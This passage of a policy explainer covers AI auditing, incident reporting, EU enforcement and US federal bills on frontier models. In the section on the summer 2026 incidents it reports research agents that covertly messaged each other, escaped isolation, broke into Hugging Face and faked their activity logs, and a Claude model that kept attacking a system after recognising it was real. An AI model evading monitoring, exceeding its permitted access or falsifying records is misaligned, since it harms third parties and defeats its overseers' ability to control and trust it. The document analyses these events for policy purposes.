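Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Mondaq mentions no duty to publish the reports, so a company could presumably disclose only favorable results.

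The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditor, the Independent Verification Organization, which must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations must report each year to the state agency and the legislature on their methods and funding. If someone sues a company over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody yet knows how much weight a court will give such an audit, but the main reason a company might volunteer for one is that it may offer some legal protection.

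On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to move faster and open the register during 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments.

A company probably can't assume that one audit will satisfy both California and Illinois. California's rules cover audits of controls needed to comply with state law, and auditors must list the California laws they work under when they register. An audit done only for Illinois may fall outside those rules. However, SB 813 directs the state to accept substantially similar work where it can, which should reduce duplication.

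### Is anyone ready to audit an AI developer?

Auditors of frontier models have almost none of the professional exams, settled standards and decades of court cases on negligence that financial auditors have. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two AI auditing laws partly because national and international AI standards were still developing, and it feared that a separate Californian regime would add to the confusion, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

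In its letter on SB 813, the Business Software Alliance argued that companies could instead use impact assessments and risk management programmes, and so avoid the problems of third-party audits. These tools are useful, but a company applies them to itself, so they can't settle whether to believe it. The letter also welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed state commission and the provisions for developing minimum safety standards. Welcoming that change weakens the industry's objection that audits lack standards, because the commission might have written some.

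The objection is still largely correct, as the December timetable for the White House accord illustrates, but it applies much more to some parts of an audit than to others. Checking whether a safety committee approved a release beforehand takes ordinary skill with records, while judging whether a biological test was hard enough takes scarce expertise. Nobody can yet certify that a model is safe in general.

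Auditors could grade their assurance, so that they claim only as much as their work supports. Accountants already do this. In a review, they give limited assurance, which means they noticed nothing wrong after fairly light checks. In a full audit, they give reasonable assurance, which requires much more evidence.

The difference is partly a matter of sampling. Suppose a developer made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own framework in ten of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has about a 34% chance of seeing none of the ten. With 60 decisions, the chance falls to about 3%. Either auditor could honestly report finding no breaches, but that finding is much stronger evidence when it rests on 60 decisions, so readers need to know how many were examined.

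For AI developers, a graded scheme might have three levels.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Published documents and records the company selects | Nothing in these records contradicts the framework |
| Audit of conduct | Records the auditor selects, and interviews with staff | The company very probably followed its framework |
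| Audit with testing | The same, plus the model with its safeguards reduced | The company's main test results also hold up when someone else repeats them |

Accounting firms could do much of the work at the lower two levels soon, and California already treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting rules. The top level needs people who can test models, and there aren't many. It would make sense to require that level first for the few most capable models and extend it to others as the profession grows.

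With graded audits, companies may buy the cheapest level and tell customers that an independent auditor has approved them. California's two tiers don't prevent this, because they grade the auditor rather than the depth of each audit. The required description of an audit's limitations helps only if someone outside the company can read it. Illinois has about a year before its audit duty begins, and could ask for every report to state the audit's level on its first page.

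## What happens after an incident or a breach?

When a model causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control, the developer may have to tell a regulator within days. The regulator can then investigate, and in the EU it can fine the developer or keep the model off the market. The first real trial of these procedures came in summer 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies told the European Commission. The California office that receives such reports said the state's law didn't require one.

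### Reportable incidents and deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice's safety chapter sets reporting deadlines in days and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.

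California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

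Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | The same |
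| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
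| All three states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights from a company's servers and nobody is hurt. A signatory to the Code would have five days to report the theft after learning that its model was involved. None of the three states would require a report, although the thief could now run the model without any safeguards.

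Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the states' definition is backwards because governments need reports to find out how dangerous an event was, but a developer owes a report only once it knows of an injury or a heightened risk. They would require developers to report weight theft and loss of control even when no harm follows.

Arnold and Llerena describe the state reports as little more than a date and a brief summary. Under the Code, a company updates its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar sequence when reporting quickly would interfere with containing the damage.

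The public can't obtain the California reports through public-records requests, but the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on the incidents that developers and members of the public have told it about.

### The summer 2026 incidents

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. The models worked as agents, with each copy carrying out long tasks by itself. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for each other on an internal server and to get online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realise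 what it meant.

OpenAI then resumed testing the models' hacking skills, with their usual safeguards reduced. Agents that were stuck on difficult problems looked for the answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company made the connection the next day and disclosed it on 21 July.

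That announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. By 24 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left supposedly isolated machines connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped.

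Anthropic told Irregular and started contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

### Which reports were due?

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Because nobody was injured, three of the four categories of reportable incident did not apply, leaving only deception.

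California's AI law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

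In late August, after Snow spoke, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception easier to argue than it was on 10 August. It is still hard to show that the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the break-in did limited harm, far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and these agents did so for weeks. The state has good reason to reconsider the question.

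Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well, because its models mostly treated their actions as part of the assigned exercise. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect, but they use the same definition and would have led to the same dispute.

The answer is clearer under the Code, provided that the AI Act covers models under test, which is disputed. Both break-ins look like serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so its report was due by 25 July. Anthropic's was due by 29 July, counting from the day it had identified all three cases. A Commission official said that both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI therefore met the deadline. Anthropic went public on 30 July and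 the official gave no date for its report, so the report could have been on time or a day late.

These deadlines all depend on the developer discovering the incident. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months and was found only because a competitor's announcement prompted a search. A developer that never checks its test records would have nothing to report. The AI Act partly closes this gap because it also requires developers to track serious incidents, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out. California's reporting rule has no equivalent requirement for tests.

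Other cases surfaced later. Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with sites run by two US government agencies. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in November that it had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

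Much of what is known about the OpenAI breach still depends on the company's cooperation. METR and Redwood studied the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Nobody outside the company has publicly tested its account of what staff knew in May.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic sent Governor Newsom proposals that supported broader incident reporting, including for models that exceed their permissions, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Broader reporting would cover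 the summer's incidents without requiring proof of deception.

### The EU's questions to developers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

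The EU sent out two sets of questions, according to Mondaq. One, about safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training-data summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

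The Commission didn't name the recipients at the time. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. At that stage the AI Office had only asked for information, although some headlines that month announced an investigation of the two American companies.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the break-ins, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the following week. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since then, and that it received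 their replies on 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December, though the decision could slip to January. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

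The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed the break-ins. If the Commission goes ahead, the companies could argue that it cannot fine them for what happened in July. A case about conduct that continued into August, such as a failure to correct an inadequate risk assessment, would be safer for the Commission.

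### From a request to a fine

The August letters were headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests to model developers as binding, with fines for ignoring them or giving misleading answers, although a company can decline to answer a simple request about a finished AI system.

If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also require the developer to correct a fault or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can take these steps without opening formal proceedings. Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, it opens proceedings when it is considering a fine.

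Before that, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. If Hugging Face's attackers had still been active in August, this would have been the obvious power to use, again assuming that the Act applied to them.

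The ordinary procedure gives the developer more time, with at least 21 days to reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence. The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons.

The developer can also see the evidence, but only after it receives the findings. Its own staff get the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file except the Commission's internal papers, but they may not share what they learn with the company. In a case about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's engineers might therefore be unable to see some of the technical evidence they are best able to interpret. The outside experts can ask for a version that the engineers may read, but the Commission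 grants this only in exceptional cases.

The Commission then issues a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks binding commitments, if the original decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. Its only deadline is a limitation period of five years from the conduct. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten. If a breach had ended on 19 July 2026, the questions of 6 November would move the deadline for a fine from July 2031 to November 2031, and further requests could extend it to July 2036. Any time the case spends before the Court of Justice is added to these limits.

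### How large are the penalties?

The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the €15 million maximum applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The 7% maximum that appears in many reports applies to banned uses of AI, not to these duties. The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent breaches, and the amount depends on how serious they were and how long they lasted.

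The state maximums are far lower than the EU's. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the publicity would hurt it more than the penalty. Ignoring exchange rates, California would need to prove 600 violations to reach the EU's €600 million, and New York or Illinois would need to prove 201.

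The threat of an order may also matter more than a fine in the EU, because a company that has to withdraw a product until it can prove compliance loses sales every day. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

It has been hard to tell whether California is enforcing its frontier AI law. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

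The state can use other laws, however. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this created a public nuisance and broke the ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it has strengthened its safeguards.

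A claim of this kind requires the state to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful under rules that legislators wrote long before anyone tested AI agents, so the result is much harder to predict than in a case about a missed reporting deadline. The claim doesn't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

An employee may know about a problem that the company hasn't reported. In Illinois, developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report, according to Latham & Watkins. California has similar protections and exempts these employees' reports from its public-records law.

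The Illinois protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who saw agents leaving each other messages, as someone at OpenAI did in May, would have no protection under the act if safety wasn't part of the job. Even a safety specialist would have to judge whether the messages indicated a catastrophic risk, and lawyers still disagree about that months later.

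The EU lets a wider group of people make reports. Since August, the AI Office has had an online tool for anyone with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors. Help Net Security describes a secure inbox through which people can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their name. EU law also forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act.

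A downstream provider can complain to the Commission about the developer of the model it uses, for example if it never received the documentation it needs or the developer hid a security problem. The complaint can't be anonymous, and the complainant must explain its case, attach what evidence it can and sign the form. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing them without a fine.

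The public has a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of model developers. The victim of an attack can use the downstream channel only if it has built a system on the model involved. Hugging Face could send the AI Office its evidence informally, as anyone can, but being hacked by a company's models did not by itself give it the right to lodge a complaint about them.

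## What would the bills before the US Congress change?

All the binding duties that American developers now have in the United States come from state law. Several bills in Congress would create federal duties. The most detailed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would also stop states from adding certain rules of their own. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

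The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two representatives published on 4 June and later split up. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the rules for frontier models went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

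### Three sizes of developer

The bill covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. It sorts developers by both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates' revenue and spending.

| Developer | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
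| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The same, plus a safety framework, an annual compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The states consider only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million in one year. A company that earned $60 million and spent $3 billion over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not in California.

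But a developer has to pass both figures to enter a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. That company would have only the basic duties. King would place a developer in a tier if it passed either figure.

### Catastrophic risk and incident reports

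The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help with. Its test for the model's help is whether that help was publicly available, rather than whether it was at expert level, as in the states' definitions.

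The bill's rules on incidents differ more from state law. State laws require a developer to report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The bill drops that condition and gives the developer 72 hours to report, starting when it has good reason to believe the incident happened. This would address Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the state laws. It would probably also have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, if the models involved were above the compute threshold. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but agents that evade their developer's restrictions for weeks would probably count.

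### Safety frameworks and compliance audits

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as they already must in California. California lets each developer decide what its framework commits it to, but the bill would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework. The bill lists the subjects these requirements must address but does not specify how strict they should be, so a lenient Under Secretary could still let developers promise very little.

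Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, much as Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, although the developer could forbid it to take notes or remove copies. The developer would have to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

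### Licensed verification organisations

A company can pass a compliance audit by following an inadequate framework. The largest developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are adequate. To get the licence, the organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods to the Under Secretary.

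The verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to say so within a week.

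A developer chooses and pays its verifier, so competition could reward leniency, although King argues that verifiers would compete on quality and lose their licences for shoddy work. The main protection against leniency is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer failed to correct it. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects verifiers from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury.

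The bill contains no general ban on deploying a model whose safeguards the verifier reports as inadequate, though the Under Secretary's rules could require some corrections.

The system would also take a long time to start. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first organisation with spare capacity gets its licence. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first such licence were then granted in March 2028, the duty to hire a verifier would begin in March 2029. The bill authorises no money for the Under Secretary's office. The June draft gave the oversight work to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

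### How much risk is acceptable?

The verifier's task is to decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The simplest way to apply this is to compare two expected values:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

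Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the main danger is an engineered epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, so the model passes if the chance of an epidemic that year is below 2%. This limit rises with the model's expected benefits. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion, half the expected benefit, and the model passes easily, though few people would consider that chance of 100,000 deaths acceptable.

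The test also doesn't account for how little it might cost the developer to reduce the danger. A $100 million filter that cut the chance of an epidemic from 1% to 0.1% would avoid $9 billion in expected harm, but the developer could pass the test without it.

The result depends heavily on what the verifier counts as a benefit. If people could get $18 billion of the $20 billion from models already on the market, the new model adds only $2 billion, and the highest acceptable chance of an epidemic falls to 0.2%. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use. The probability of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate because there is so little past experience to base it on. If one expert estimates 0.01% and another 5%, the expected harm ranges from $100 million to $50 billion.

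A verifier could still make the standard workable by setting limits in advance. For each kind of catastrophe, it could calculate the highest probability that the model's added benefits would justify, then divide that by ten as a safety margin. In the example, the limit would be 0.02%. No test can directly measure a probability that small, so the verifier would have to decide what evidence would make it believable that the risk is below the limit. It might require an uplift study in which beginners do no better with the model than without it, and several weeks in which skilled testers fail to get past the safeguards. It could also recommend any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

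The definition does not require this more cautious approach. Unless the Under Secretary insists on it when approving a verifier's methods, developers could hire whichever verifier makes the most optimistic estimates.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary wouldn't need to find that a disaster was likely, because a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material.

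The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but could choose the officer who conducts it.

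A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. A developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken one could keep a product off the market for up to 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could carry up to 10 years in prison.

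The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, a president couldn't cite such a risk to turn the voluntary reviews under the June 2026 order into a compulsory hold.

### Open weights and a threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. If a developer first offers a model through its own servers and later publishes the weights, the bill lists that step as an example of a "substantial modification". When such a change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to publish a new transparency report before or at the time of the release. The Under Secretary would write the criteria for which changes qualify. A new assessment makes sense when weights are published, because an earlier one may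 have relied on filters that anyone with the weights can leave out.

The framework's security duty covers only "nonpublic" weights, so it ends once the developer publishes a model's weights. An emergency order would also cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

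No public estimate has established that any open-weight model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the bill might not cover any open-weight models today. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. When setting them, the Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which usually justify lowering a threshold because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became as dangerous as the models the bill covers, only Congress could extend the law to it.

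King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold and add high benchmark scores as a second way for a model to qualify. Both changes would make the bill much stronger, especially for open-weight models.

### Who could stop a model under other proposals?

Several proposals compete with the FRONTIER Act, including Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Three others take different approaches to the same decision.

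The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to testing by the Department of Energy. A developer that didn't take part couldn't deploy its model, even as open source, and would pay at least $1 million a day for breaking the rule. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming report. The results would mainly help Congress decide what to require later.

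Anthropic, which the law would regulate, has given members of Congress a draft bill under which only the Department of Commerce could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This would protect developers from mistaken or political decisions more than the FRONTIER Act would, but a judge would have to understand the technical evidence quickly.

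Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent systems without requiring officials to find that a particular one is dangerous. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Banning systems for their capabilities avoids weighing benefits against disasters, but the definition would be very hard to apply, and some people would say that current models already meet it.

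### From an executive order to a narrower clause

Congress has disagreed most over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. An order like this can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the time (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). But political pressure can still keep a state bill from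 passing. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier models "unfixable". The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the freeze would have covered California's AB 2013, a law on training data that has little to do with catastrophic risk. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

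The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, could therefore probably continue. AB 2013 would probably survive too. The narrower clause won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

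Unlike the draft's freeze, the new clause has no end date. The meaning of the word "new" in the clause is also unclear. King takes it to refer to future state laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The summary's reading is supported by the clause's ban on enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, but a court would have to decide.

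The part on incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model, while the bill's own reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, it would prevent a state from requiring the developer of a smaller model to report the theft of its weights, even though no federal rule would require a report.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules for one product. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government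 about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it assumes faster AI adoption would bring.

This argument is weakest for the laws that the FRONTIER Act would override. The three state laws on frontier models are so similar that a company can write one framework for all of them, and they apply to few small businesses. One of Schruers's main examples was conflicting rules on checking users' ages, but the bill would leave most of those rules in place because they protect minors. A better argument for the bill is that it would offer things no state law does, including federal minimum requirements and licensed verifiers.

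Opponents don't want states to lose the power to pass stricter laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling", Roll Call (2026) reported. States acted first because Congress didn't, and they can revise their laws sooner if the technology changes. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the December panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety, a division close to the one in the FRONTIER Act.

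A possible compromise is floor preemption, under which a federal law replaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. Rules would be less uniform for companies, although a large developer could often satisfy every state by following the strictest. Congress would need to say how courts should compare two laws. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone has been hurt. That deadline is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, but the duty covers fewer incidents.

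### After the November 2026 elections

The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so the FRONTIER Act has very little time left in its present form. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December.

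On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that adopts floor preemption. The revision would also widen the duty to report incidents and require disclosures and audits when a developer lets AI do most of the work of building its next models (recursive self-improvement). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

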